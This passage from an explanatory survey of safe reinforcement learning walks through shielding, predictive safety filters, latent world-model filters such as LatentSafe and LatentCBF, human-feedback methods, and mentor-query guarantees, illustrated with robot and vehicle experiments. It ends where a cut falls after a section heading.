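A filter can check an existing backup policy instead of searching for an escape. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) describes a filter that simulates the proposed action for one step and then the backup policy for up to *N* steps. The filter accepts the action if the simulated system avoids the failure set and reaches a region where the backup policy can keep it safe forever. Otherwise the backup policy acts.

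As with the predictive safety filter, a rescue is always available, because when the filter refuses an action, it starts a rescue that an earlier check has already confirmed. The time for a check grows only in proportion to *N*, and if a check takes too long, the filter can safely refuse the action.

This saves computation but makes the filter cruder. With the wall 18 metres away, shielding rejects the acceleration of 3 and brakes fully, which slows the car to 7.5 metres per second. At the next step the car has 13.6 metres left and would need only 12.2 to accelerate again and stop, so shielding accepts the acceleration. The car alternates between braking and accelerating, whereas the predictive safety filter would have reduced the first acceleration to 2.5.

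Bastani tested shielding on a simulated cart that had to move right while balancing a pole. The task policy had trained on 200-step runs. In 1,000-step runs, it almost never kept the pole within its limits by itself, but with the shield the pole stayed within them throughout. A version of the shield without a learned recovery policy was just as safe, but the cart hardly moved because it had to stay close to positions where the pole was already balanced. The shield's check used an exact simulation of the cart, which would not be possible with a real one.

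When disturbances are random, one successful simulation doesn't show that the backup policy will succeed in reality. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) therefore estimates, with a statistical guarantee, the set of states that the backup policy could lead to, and checks the whole set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) does something similar with a learned model, accepting actions from which recovery is highly probable. Checking every training step takes up most of this method's training time.

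A backup policy that only stops the agent can also keep it from ever reaching its goal. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) found in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary shielding often intervened more as training went on, because the task policy learned to head straight for the goal and kept running into the same obstacle. They added a planner that looks five steps ahead for the most rewarding way around the obstacle. The backup policy must still be able to stop the agent safely from every state on the planned route.

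In eight simulated tasks with moving obstacles, this reduced the average number of interventions per run from 90 to 21. In the hardest task, with two rotating walls around the goal, most agents with ordinary shielding never got past the first wall, while agents with the planner learned to pass both. Planning took 0.4 seconds per step in unoptimised code, and the car from the example would travel 4 metres in that time. The method also assumes a perfect model.

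### Race cars and quadrotors

Tearle and colleagues tested the predictive safety filter on real 1:28-scale miniature racing cars, on a track 80 centimetres wide. The filter ran 80 times per second and planned 60 steps ahead, which is three quarters of a second. A person drove with a joystick, at first sensibly and then deliberately failing to turn at corners or swerving towards the wall. The filter kept the car on the track throughout the lap and left the sensible commands almost unchanged.

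A neural network then learned to drive by imitating a planning controller. In its first session it tried to cut corners and the filter intervened repeatedly, but a few sessions later the filter made almost no large corrections. The experiment shows that the method can run on a fast machine, but Tearle and colleagues give no failure rate over many laps.

The guarantee also didn't hold strictly on this track. The final safe set consisted of states close to steady driving along the centre line. The calculation behind it assumed a bend of constant curvature, so the proof didn't apply where one bend met another. Tearle and colleagues also treated the track edges as soft limits so that the search always had a solution.

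If a filter minimises only the present correction, it can work against the task policy at the safety boundary and make quadrotors, small drones with four propellers, oscillate. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) point out in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* that these oscillations can endanger safety as well as performance, because a model may be inaccurate for such rapid changes.

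One filter simulates the task policy several steps ahead and minimises the total correction predicted over those steps, so it intervenes earlier and more gently. On a real drone, counting corrections over ten steps instead of one reduced the average oscillation near the boundary from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres.

The task policy can also learn to avoid corrections. *Safety Filtering While Training* subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows with the square of the correction, so the agent learns from proposing a dangerous action before anything goes wrong. It also starts training runs only from states where the filter's search finds a plan.

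### Making the system settle

A system can stay within its limits forever and still wander about without settling. Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, added a condition that draws it towards a target. Each plan has a cost,

*J* = ℓ(*s*<sub>0</sub>, *a*<sub>0</sub>) + … + ℓ(*s*<sub>*N*−1</sub>, *a*<sub>*N*−1</sub>) + *V*(*s*<sub>*N*</sub>),

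where ℓ grows with the distance from the target and *V* accounts for the cost after the plan ends. The filter accepts only plans whose cost is below a bound, and the bound falls over time.

Suppose the current plan costs 100 and its first step accounts for 10. With a suitable final set, the rest of the plan plus one more action costs at most 90, so the next bound can be from 90 to just under 100. A bound of 90 forces rapid progress, and raising it to 98 gives the task policy more freedom.

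Milios and colleagues prove two levels of stability, and the designer's choice of the bound and the costs determines which one holds. At the weaker level, the system eventually settles at the target but may first pass through it and move away, which can help with collecting training data. At the stronger level, the system has to stay at the target once it arrives.

Cost conditions like this can reject many harmless plans. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) uses a neural network to propose whole plans and a filter to check their safety and cost. For a robot arm, the system could use only 4.4 percent of the proposals under a strict cost test. A tolerance that depended on the current step's cost raised this to 97.1 percent and preserved the proof that the system converges.

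### Final sets and computing time

The designer has to find a final safe set for each machine. The simplest choice is a state of rest, such as a parked car or a hovering drone, but such a small set makes the filter restrictive. To get a larger set, Wabersich and Zeilinger approximate the system with linear equations near a steady state. They compute a simple feedback controller and an ellipsoid of states in which it works for these equations. They then use the full model to search the ellipsoid for a state where the controller fails, and shrink the ellipsoid until the search finds none.

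Such a search can miss a counterexample, so they recommend repeating it from many random starting points. Tearle and colleagues ran theirs 1,000 times and found no failures, which is good evidence but not a proof.

The filter must find a plan before the next action is due. Searching only from the current state avoids the huge grid needed to compute the maximal safe set, but it can still be slow. *Shield-Loco* (2026) uses a predictive filter to choose where a four-legged robot puts its feet. Planning eight steps ahead instead of six led to gentler interventions but increased the planning time from about 200 milliseconds to about 400. The delay was acceptable because a separate, faster controller kept the robot balanced.

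A controller in *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) had 10 milliseconds to make each decision. Planning took at most 8.29 milliseconds in 99 percent of cycles, but 8 percent of cycles missed the deadline once the other checks were included. Faster code might prevent these misses. *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026) describes a filter that starts each search from the previous plan, a common way to shorten the search.

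The stored plan also helps when a search finishes late. In the robot-arm experiments with the neural network, a full search took 5.7 to 39 milliseconds, depending on the plan's length, while moving to the next action of a stored plan took about 0.1 milliseconds.

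## Filters that predict failures in a learned world model

A predictive safety filter needs equations for how the machine moves and a formula for its safety limits. Engineers have both for a race car on a track, but nobody has equations for how sweets slide around in an open bag, or a formula for which positions count as a spill. Yet anyone can recognise a spill in a photograph. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduces LatentSafe, a filter for such failures. It learns a model of what a robot's actions lead to from camera recordings, and uses that model to determine when a failure can still be avoided.

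The bag has a point of no return, as in the example of the car and the wall. If a robot yanks the bag upwards by its closed end, there is a moment when all the sweets are still inside but will fall out even if the robot stops at once. The state at that moment is in the unsafe set, although an image of it shows no spill.

### From camera images to a safety score

The first part of LatentSafe is an encoder, a neural network that compresses what the robot senses into a list of numbers, the latent *z*. A second network, the latent dynamics, takes a latent and an action and predicts the next latent, *z′*. Together they form the world model, which learns from recordings by predicting what the robot sensed next, so nobody has to specify where the sweets are or how a bag folds.

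A failure classifier then gives each latent a score ℓ(*z*), which should be positive for harmless images and negative for images of a failure. Training minimises the sum of two averages:

- max(0, δ − ℓ(*z*)) over the safe images
- max(0, δ + ℓ(*z*)) over the failure images

With δ = 0.75, safe images that score at least 0.75 and failure images that score −0.75 or less add nothing to the sum. People label only failures they can see, so they don't have to judge when a spill became unavoidable.

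The safety critic estimates whether failure can still be avoided from a latent state *z*. It uses the discounted worst-case equation of Fisac and colleagues, but replaces the distance to an obstacle with the failure margin ℓ(*z*) and averages over the next latent states that the world model predicts. The critic's value *V*(*z*) and a backup policy train together, using only rollouts simulated by the world model. Each rollout starts from a recorded image, and the latent dynamics generate the rest. Nakamura and colleagues kept the rollouts short, at 25 steps in one experiment, because longer predictions drift away from the recorded data.

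At run time, the world model predicts the latent *z′* that would follow the task policy's proposed action, and the backup policy takes over unless *V*(*z′*) exceeds a threshold ε. In theory ε could be zero, but the researchers set it to 0.3 or 0.4 to allow for errors.

The filter can protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict, so the recordings have to include some failures. The method suits failures that do little damage when caused on purpose, such as spilled sweets.

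### A car with a known answer

The researchers measured how much accuracy LatentSafe loses by learning from images. They simulated a car that drives at constant speed and has to steer around a round obstacle. The car has only three state variables, so they could compute the exact unsafe set on a grid. LatentSafe learned from 2,000 recordings of random driving, each containing images and the car's heading. For comparison, the researchers trained a critic that received the car's true position, its equations of motion and its distance from the obstacle.

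| Critic's information | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Backup avoided a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and heading | 1.4% | 2.7% | from 240 of 250 starts |
| True state and equations | 5.0% | 1.0% | from 246 of 250 starts |

The rates are the share of states misclassified, and a perfect backup would have succeeded from all 250 starts. Learning from images worsened the results very little here, though the scene was simple and the recordings covered it thoroughly.

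When the researchers removed all right turns from the recordings, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. These were false alarms, caused by the lack of right turns in the world model's training data.

### Toppling blocks

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. The arm could touch, push and tilt the red blocks, so a rule against collisions would not have helped. In one failed run of 28 steps, the classifier detected no failure until the last step, when the blocks had fallen over. The critic's value was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip.

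The researchers had trained the task policy with a penalty for toppling blocks. They tested it alone, with LatentSafe, and with a filter based on the risk critic from SQRL. They trained this critic in the same world model and paired it with a lowest-risk backup policy.

| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
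| SQRL, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| LatentSafe | 80% | 20% | 0% |

LatentSafe did best on every measure, but it still toppled blocks in 10 of 50 runs, compared with 18 without a filter. Nakamura and colleagues describe SQRL as extremely sensitive to its threshold. They report results for LatentSafe at only one threshold, so the table doesn't show whether LatentSafe is less sensitive.

### An open bag of sweets

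The main test used a physical robot arm with two cameras and an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of careful lifts and 150 of spills. One researcher labelled them in about two and a half hours, because they only had to mark the frame where each spill began.

To get a task policy that would reliably lift the bag the wrong way, the researchers sealed the bag, demonstrated lifting it by the closed end, and trained a policy to imitate the demonstrations. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, and often lost about 85 percent of the contents. With LatentSafe, it spilled in 4 of 15. Three of those spills lost a single sweet each, and the fourth lost 24 percent of the contents. A policy trained on good lifts spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it.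 The same filter worked when a person steered the arm by remote control. It stopped a sharp upward pull, slowed a sideways swing, and did not change a lift by the open end.

Next, the researchers replayed a recorded unsafe lift with unfamiliar bags and backgrounds. The filter still prevented spills when the bag was a different colour or a black cloth covered the table. It failed with bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. With the classic M&M's, the backup policy took over before any sweets fell out, but too late to prevent a spill. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags as bags, while the latent dynamics had learned only how a Skittles bag moves. Such errors carry over into the safety value, as *When World Models Lie* (2026) points out, and LatentSafe has no check for them.

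### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

The safest thing to do with an open bag is to leave it on the table, so when LatentSafe's backup policy takes over, it may avoid a spill by never lifting the bag. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, developed a version called LatentCBF that adjusts the proposed action instead. It uses the critic as a control barrier function, here with positive values for safe states. An action *a* passes if

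*Q*(*z*, *a*) − ε ≥ α (*Q*(*z*, *a*<sub>backup</sub>) − ε),

where *Q*(*z*, *a*) is the critic's value for taking action *a*, and α is a number between 0 and 1.

If α is 0.85, ε is 0.05 and the backup's action scores 0.65, any action that scores at least 0.56 passes. Closer to danger, where the backup's action scores 0.15, the threshold falls to 0.135. Each step can use up at most 15 percent of the remaining margin, so the filter starts making small corrections well before the boundary. A switching filter with the same ε would accept any action that scores above 0.05 and completely replace all others.

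To find the correction, the filter samples actions from the task policy and the backup policy, discards those that fail the test, and carries out the one closest to the task policy's proposal. If none passes, the filter uses the backup policy. Scoring 7,600 actions took about 10 milliseconds, because the critic scores an action without predicting the next latent. A version that predicted the next latent took 115 milliseconds to score 30 actions.

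### Why the failure margin must be gradual

The test works only if the critic gives a slightly risky action a slightly lower score. LatentSafe's critic doesn't, because its failure classifier learned only to separate safe images from failure images. For the car and the wall, this is like replacing the distance to the wall with +1 before contact and −1 afterwards. The value is then close to +1 wherever the car can still stop, whether it has 50 metres to spare or 5 centimetres, so the filter can't rank the actions until the last moment.

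Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues prove a limit on how steep the value can be:

*L*<sub>V</sub> ≤ *L*<sub>ℓ</sub> × max{1, (1 − γ) / (1 − γ*L*<sub>f</sub>)}.

*L*<sub>V</sub> and *L*<sub>ℓ</sub> are the steepest slopes of the value and the failure margin. γ is the discount factor, and *L*<sub>f</sub> is the largest factor by which one step can magnify a small difference between two states. With γ = 0.9 and *L*<sub>f</sub> = 1.05, the value is at most 1.8 times as steep as the margin.

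The proof requires γ*L*<sub>f</sub> < 1. With the discount factor of 0.995 used in their experiments, *L*<sub>f</sub> would have to stay below about 1.005, and they acknowledge that contact between objects can magnify differences far more. The theorem also gives only an upper limit. It shows that a gradual margin is enough for a gradual value, but it doesn't show that a steep margin always produces a steep value, and the evidence for that comes from their experiments.

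They trained a gradual margin from the same safe-or-failed labels by combining three objectives. The first raises the average score of safe latents and lowers that of failures. The second penalises the margin if its slope differs from a small target at points on the straight line between a safe latent and a failed one. The third penalises scores with the wrong sign, so that zero still marks the boundary. In a car simulation, this reduced the largest jump in the margin between two steps from 1.2 to 0.17 without making the margin less accurate at recognising failures.

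LatentSafe's critic learns from the backup policy's actions, which may never include gripping the bag. LatentCBF has to compare actions close to the task policy's, so the task policy controls half of the imagined runs used to train its critic. Without those runs, the arm moved erratically and spilled sweets in 20 percent of trials in one test. But training this way fits the critic to one fixed task policy, whereas LatentSafe protected a human operator and two different policies without retraining. In reinforcement learning the task policy keeps changing, so the critic would need new training runs as it changed.

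For the final test, the researchers trained a task policy on both good and bad grips and ran it 60 times with each filter, from three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Never lifted the bag | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching, gradual margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF, classifier margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF, gradual margin | 0% | 20% | 80% |

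The switching filter prevented every spill but did not increase the total number of successful lifts. LatentCBF had the same problem with the old classifier margin, so it needed the gradual margin. From the starting state where the policy varied between grips, even the full method left the bag on the table in 60 percent of runs. Its corrections sometimes moved the arm into positions that the task policy had never learned to handle.

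The car simulation supports the same conclusion less strongly. Compared with switching, LatentCBF reduced the average size of an intervention by 45 percent with the gradual margin (from 2.0 to 1.1) and by 13 percent with the classifier margin (from 1.5 to 1.3). Much of the gap between these reductions arises because switching made larger interventions with the gradual margin, while LatentCBF's interventions were close in size with either margin.

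### Failures the camera cannot see

All these experiments assume that the robot's sensors show whether a failure has happened. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies what a latent filter does when the sensors don't show this.

Researchers simulated a vehicle that can drive across a hot region but fails if it gets too hot. An infrared camera always shows the vehicle's temperature, but an ordinary camera shows burn marks only after the vehicle has left the region. The researchers trained one filter on ordinary images and another on both kinds, then started the vehicle cool and stationary inside the hot region.

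With infrared, the backup policy accelerated out before the vehicle overheated. With the ordinary camera alone, failures appeared in the filter's world model only when the vehicle left, so the policy learned to stay put, which kept the failure out of view without preventing it.

The researchers also built a physical version in which a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hot plate, and the backup policy had to lift the pan before the wax overheated. Infrared brightness defined overheating, so the filter with infrared input received the same quantity that determined the labels. The table shows how well each world model classified held-out recordings at the current moment and 16 steps ahead.

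| Task | Misses, camera only | Misses, with infrared | False alarms, camera only | False alarms, with infrared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, now | 5% | 1% | 14% | 4% |
| Vehicle, 16 steps ahead | 4% | 4% | 12% | 5% |
| Wax, now | 0% | 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| Wax, 16 steps ahead | 19% | 20% | 16% | 0.4% |

The camera-only models miss about as many failures as the others, except when classifying the vehicle's current state. But the camera-only filter lifted the pan in only 3 of 20 trials, while the filter with infrared did so reliably. The camera-only filter usually took over early enough, but its world model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating, so the backup policy never learned to lift it. A false alarm normally only reduces performance, but a false alarm about the action that would prevent a failure can cause that failure.

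Kim and colleagues propose a measure that reveals missing information more clearly than accuracy does. It is the share of the uncertainty about safety that an image removes:

(*H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*X*)) / *H*(*Y*).

*H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty (entropy) about the label *Y*, safe or unsafe, before seeing the image *X*, and *H*(*Y*|*X*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A score of 0 means the image gives no information about the label, and 1 means it determines the label. In the vehicle task, ordinary images scored 0.18 and infrared images 0.91. The accuracies, 86 and 98 percent, look much closer, partly because always answering "safe" would be right about 72 percent of the time. With the wax, the scores were 0.22 and 0.80.

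### Infrared during training only

Fitting every robot with an infrared camera may be impractical, so Kim and colleagues used one only during training. Their encoder receives ordinary images, but the world model has to reconstruct both the ordinary and the infrared image from the latent, so it must learn to infer heat from the images and actions of the preceding steps.

With this training, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials using only the ordinary camera. It still couldn't detect exactly when the wax was about to overheat, so it often intervened earlier than necessary. The proposed measure is also limited because it doesn't count the information that the latent accumulates over time. The new encoder scored only 0.15 on single images, no better than the filter that failed.

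Some facts can't be inferred from past camera images either. In another task, a robot handled an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The researchers set each filter's threshold to meet the same target for missed spills. The camera-only filter had to refuse any action with a predicted spill probability of 2 percent or more, while a filter with a touch sensor could allow actions with a predicted probability of up to 24 percent.

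### What the encoder leaves out

A world model's latent can omit a hazard that is visible to the camera. World models are often trained only to predict their own next latent, and *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) shows that an encoder can do this perfectly while discarding the motions that grow out of control unless the robot corrects them. The paper proposes training the model to also reconstruct the robot's action from the latents, so that the encoder has to keep whatever the robot can influence.

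That remedy may not help with hazards the robot can't influence. In *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, Pendharkar (2026) compared six ways of training an encoder, testing whether each preserved a feature that the agent needed to know about but could not affect. Every predictive method that ignored reward, including one that reconstructed actions, left the feature almost unreadable from the latent. A method that also predicted reward kept it. But predicting reward doesn't guarantee safety. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models* that two situations can look the same for predicting reward and still call for different safe actions.

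Adding safety labels to a world model's training may not be enough to make it retain safety-relevant information. In a maze experiment in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026), a world model trained with these labels still retained little about a block that was visible in its images, while a separate encoder trained only on the labels retained that information.

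Even a good latent leaves some outcomes uncertain. Whether a fried egg slides off a spatula or flips over depends partly on how much oil is underneath, which the robot can't see. LatentSafe averages over the possible next latents, so if an action leads to a value of 0.5 nine times in ten and −1 otherwise, its average of 0.35 would pass a threshold of 0.3. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) instead trains the filter against the worst plausible next latent. Deciding what counts as plausible is hard, because safe actions would look dangerous if the world model predicted failures that can't happen. The method allows only latents that are close to the model's own prediction and similar to the model's training data. On a physical robot arm, this reduced the failure rate from 44 to 13 percent.

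## Predicting a catastrophe that has never happened in training

LatentSafe learned to predict spills partly from 150 recordings of spills. Nobody can collect 150 recordings of a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, so the car has to avoid this harm without any real examples, even though its designers know exactly what they want to prevent.

If training includes no catastrophes, a system's knowledge of the danger has to come from elsewhere. The table lists five possible sources for a car that must never hit a wall.

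| Source | Example | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Staged failures | The car hits walls in a simulator, or foam walls on a test track | Real crashes develop in the same way |
| Near misses | The car stops 20 centimetres from a wall | Danger becomes visible before harm occurs |
| Human judgement | A person watches an imagined drive and marks the dangerous moments | The person recognises the danger, and the imagined drive is realistic |
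| Extrapolation | A model learns how the brakes work on an open road | The brakes work in the same way near a wall |
| Other environments | The controller has trained with many other cars and roads | The new car and road resemble the old ones |

Recovery RL used staged failures when its researchers steered the agent into obstacles on purpose.

### Dangers learned in other environments

An agent can crash in a simulator as often as it needs to, but it must then recognise the same danger in a place it has never seen. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) tested this with five-by-five grid worlds, each with one lava square and one goal. After training, the agent had a single attempt at each new grid. Even agents trained on 1,000 grids walked into lava on some of the new ones.

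Averaging the action values of nine separately trained networks significantly reduced these catastrophes, and so did adding a classifier that had learned from the lava accidents in training to block dangerous actions. With more than 100 training grids, however, the agent with the classifier reached the goal less often than the agent without it, possibly because of false alarms.

Kenton and colleagues then tried CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs towards a coin and has to jump over lava. Combining five agents brought no significant improvement, and they didn't test the blocking classifier in this game. In the grids, the catastrophe immediately follows the fatal step, but in CoinRun the agent jumps, can't change course in mid-air, and lands in the lava several steps later. The researchers suspect that this delay made it harder to generalise about the danger.

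They also tested whether the five agents could predict a catastrophe and call a human. The warning score combined the average and the spread of the agents' estimates of future reward. Including the spread improved predictions one step ahead after training on only 10 levels, but it helped less for predictions ten steps ahead or after training on 25 levels. The spread therefore helped most one step before the agent landed in the lava, when it was already in the air and a warning came too late to be useful.

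An agent can also be more cautious in a new environment from the start. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) trained several networks to predict the results of actions across varied simulators, where catastrophes did no harm. In a new environment, the agent ranks each plan by the average of the worst half of its predicted rewards. Suppose the predictions for one plan are 10, 10, 8 and −4, and for another they are all 5. The first plan has the higher average, 6 against 5, but its worst half averages 2, so the agent chooses the second. As the agent gains experience, the predictions converge and the agent becomes less cautious.

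In four simulated tasks, including driving a wider car and balancing a longer pole than in training, this agent had fewer catastrophic failures and earned more reward than agents using other adaptation methods. It still failed sometimes. Its caution depends on the networks disagreeing, and if every training car had good brakes, they might all make the same wrong prediction for a car with bad ones.

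### Asking people about imagined behaviour

People can recognise many dangers that they have never experienced. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, used this ability in a method called ReQueST:

1. A model of the environment trains on recorded behaviour.
2. A search through the model produces imagined runs that are worth asking about.
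3. A person labels each step of these runs as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels, and the process returns to step 2 until the person is satisfied.
5. The agent plans its actions using the environment model and the predicted labels.

The search looks for four kinds of run. Runs on which the networks disagree show where more labels would help. Runs with the highest predicted reward can expose bad behaviour that the networks wrongly score as good. Runs with the lowest predicted reward provide examples of danger. Runs unlike any earlier ones add variety.

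In one test, an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal in one corner without entering a trap in the opposite corner. During training, it started near the goal. Methods that collected feedback only on the agent's real movements never learned about the trap, and 75 percent of runs failed when the agent later started near the trap. ReQueST identified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

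This test was easier than it sounds because the user was a program that always gave the correct label. The search could also place the agent anywhere in the square, even if the movement was impossible under the model. Reddy and colleagues designed the task so that ReQueST would need this freedom. The result shows that labels for imagined states can replace accidents, but it hardly tests whether a learned model can generate dangerous states that were absent from its training data.

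In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with real people and a more realistic scene. Their agent saw a platform through a first-person camera and had to collect three apples without falling off the edge. Twenty people each spent eight hours exploring the platform, with instructions not to fall. A network learned from their 15,000 recordings to predict what the camera would show after each action. One person then spent ten hours rating clips generated by the network, moment by moment, giving the lowest rating whenever the agent got too close to the edge.

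A standard reinforcement learning agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on the platform. ReQueST's training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them mistakes by the people exploring. Its agent collected two apples on average, while the standard agent collected all three.

The researchers tested whether the model needed falls in its training data by removing every recording that contained one and repeating the rest of the process, including the ratings. The new agent was about as safe as the old one. It probably didn't need to predict a fall, because the ratings already marked the area near the edge as dangerous.

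That approach needs a visible danger zone around the harm, and some tasks don't have one. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the change from safe to unsafe is almost instant. The robot could practise with plastic cups, but its model would have to generalise to porcelain.

ReQueST teaches the task policy what to avoid and doesn't block its actions. A filter could use the same learned ratings as a danger score, though neither team tested this.

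### Sharing the lesson of one catastrophe

If the first catastrophe can't be prevented, a shield can at least stop it from happening again. The shield in Shperberg, Liu and Stone's *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) stores each catastrophic state-action pair in a table and blocks it from then on. Action pruning uses the same kind of table, but its entries come from a human's decisions to block instead of from accidents.

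Several agents can share the table. In a grid world with lava, ten agents with a shared table learned the best policy about ten times faster than ten agents with separate tables, and made fewer catastrophic mistakes as a group. Cars in a fleet could share a table in the same way, so that all of them learn from one car's crash.

The table has to contain the action that made the catastrophe unavoidable, which may not be the last action before it. If a car hits the wall after holding its speed, blocking "hold speed at 1 metre" is useless, because the crash was already unavoidable at 9.5 metres. The useful entry is "hold speed at 10.5 metres". Shperberg and colleagues assume the agent is told which action was the mistake, and suggest a simulator or an accident investigation could supply this.

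A table also can't generalise. The researchers designed their grid so that lava on one square gave the agent no information about lava on another, to imitate unrelated hazards such as a dog in the road and a patch of ice. Each new hazard therefore causes at least one catastrophe. Sharing the table across a fleet works well for common hazards, but rare ones may keep appearing for as long as the fleet is in use. A learned classifier could recognise similar hazards in advance, but it could also block safe actions or fail to block a known mistake.

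### Why trial and error cannot give a guarantee

Suppose an agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. No learning algorithm can guarantee a good result, because the agent can only find out which action is which by taking one of them.

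Some theoretical guarantees avoid the problem by assuming that someone periodically resets the agent. Others compare the agent only with what it could still achieve from its present state. An agent permanently trapped where every action is equally bad meets that standard whatever it does.

A mentor who can show the right action solves the two-action problem, but a few questions may not be enough in a larger world. Plaut and colleagues proved this in their earlier paper, using roughly the following construction. The state is a number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. The safe action varies independently from section to section.

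An agent that asks 1,000 questions over a million steps learns about at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000, so it takes the risky action about 450,000 times. The expected number of catastrophes is 450,000 / 40,000, or about 11. The agent has roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding them all, whereas the mentor would certainly have avoided catastrophe.

### Acting alone only in familiar states

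To get a positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's advice carries over between similar states. Let μ(*s*, *a*) be the probability that action *a* avoids catastrophe in state *s*, and let *m*(*s*) be the mentor's action there. For any two states *s* and *s′*, they assume

|μ(*s*, *m*(*s*)) − μ(*s*, *m*(*s′*))| ≤ *L* × (distance between *s* and *s′*).

If *L* is 0.001 per metre, following advice that the mentor gave 3 metres away adds at most 0.003 to the risk. The agent doesn't need to know *L*, but it must measure the distance correctly.

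They also assume that the mentor follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn, such as "brake below a certain distance". For some classes, the states must also be partly random, so that they can't be chosen to defeat the agent. In the construction with 10,000 sections, no such simple rule exists.

At each step, the algorithm works like this:

1. A learner that predicts the mentor's behaviour proposes an action.
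2. The agent finds the nearest stored state in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If this state is no further away than a threshold ε, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do, and stores the answer.

The agent also asks at random times, so that the learner gets more examples.

Suppose the threshold is 3 metres, and the mentor has held speed at 32 metres from the wall and braked at 13 metres. If the learner proposes holding speed at 30 metres, the agent does so. If it proposes holding speed at 12 metres, the agent asks the mentor, because the mentor's only advice within 3 metres of that point was to brake.

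The learner can still be wrong in a familiar state, but each such error adds at most *L*ε to the risk. The total added risk is therefore at most *L*ε times the number of errors. For a run of *T* steps with *n* state variables, Plaut and colleagues set

ε = *T*<sup>−1/(*n*+1)</sup>.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of errors grows at most like *T*<sup>1/(2*n*+2)</sup>. Multiplying this by ε gives the guarantees:

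- The total risk of catastrophe, beyond the mentor's own, is at most about *T*<sup>−1/(2*n*+2)</sup>.
- The expected number of questions is at most about *T*<sup>(2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)</sup>.

The guaranteed limit on risk falls as the planned run length *T* grows, even though a longer run offers more chances for a catastrophe. This is because a larger *T* sets a stricter threshold, which makes the agent ask more questions in total. The share of steps with a question still falls towards zero.

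The later paper also proves that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, even though the agent starts with no knowledge, never gets a reset and never observes its reward. Both guarantees are relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor may be just as reckless.

### How the number of questions grows

Suppose each state variable has ten possible ranges, and a state is familiar only if the mentor has already given advice for the same combination of ranges. If the only variable is the distance to the wall, the agent needs to ask the mentor ten questions to cover every state. Adding speed makes 100 combinations, and adding the slipperiness of the road makes 1,000. Halving the width of every range doubles the number of questions when there is one variable and multiplies it by 64 when there are six.

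The table compares this count with the theorem's limit on questions in a run of a million steps, with all constants set to 1.

| State variables | Combinations to cover | Limit on questions | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 2 | 100 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 178,000 | 18% |
| 6 | 1 million | 373,000 | 37% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 534,000 | 53% |

With ten variables, the upper limit on the share of steps at which the agent asks a question falls to 10 percent only after 10<sup>22</sup> steps, or about 30 trillion years at ten decisions a second. An agent that visits only a small part of the possible states may need to ask far fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that with many variables the limit is barely better than asking at every step. They suggest that starting with recorded examples could lower the limit considerably.

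### Which assumption fails first

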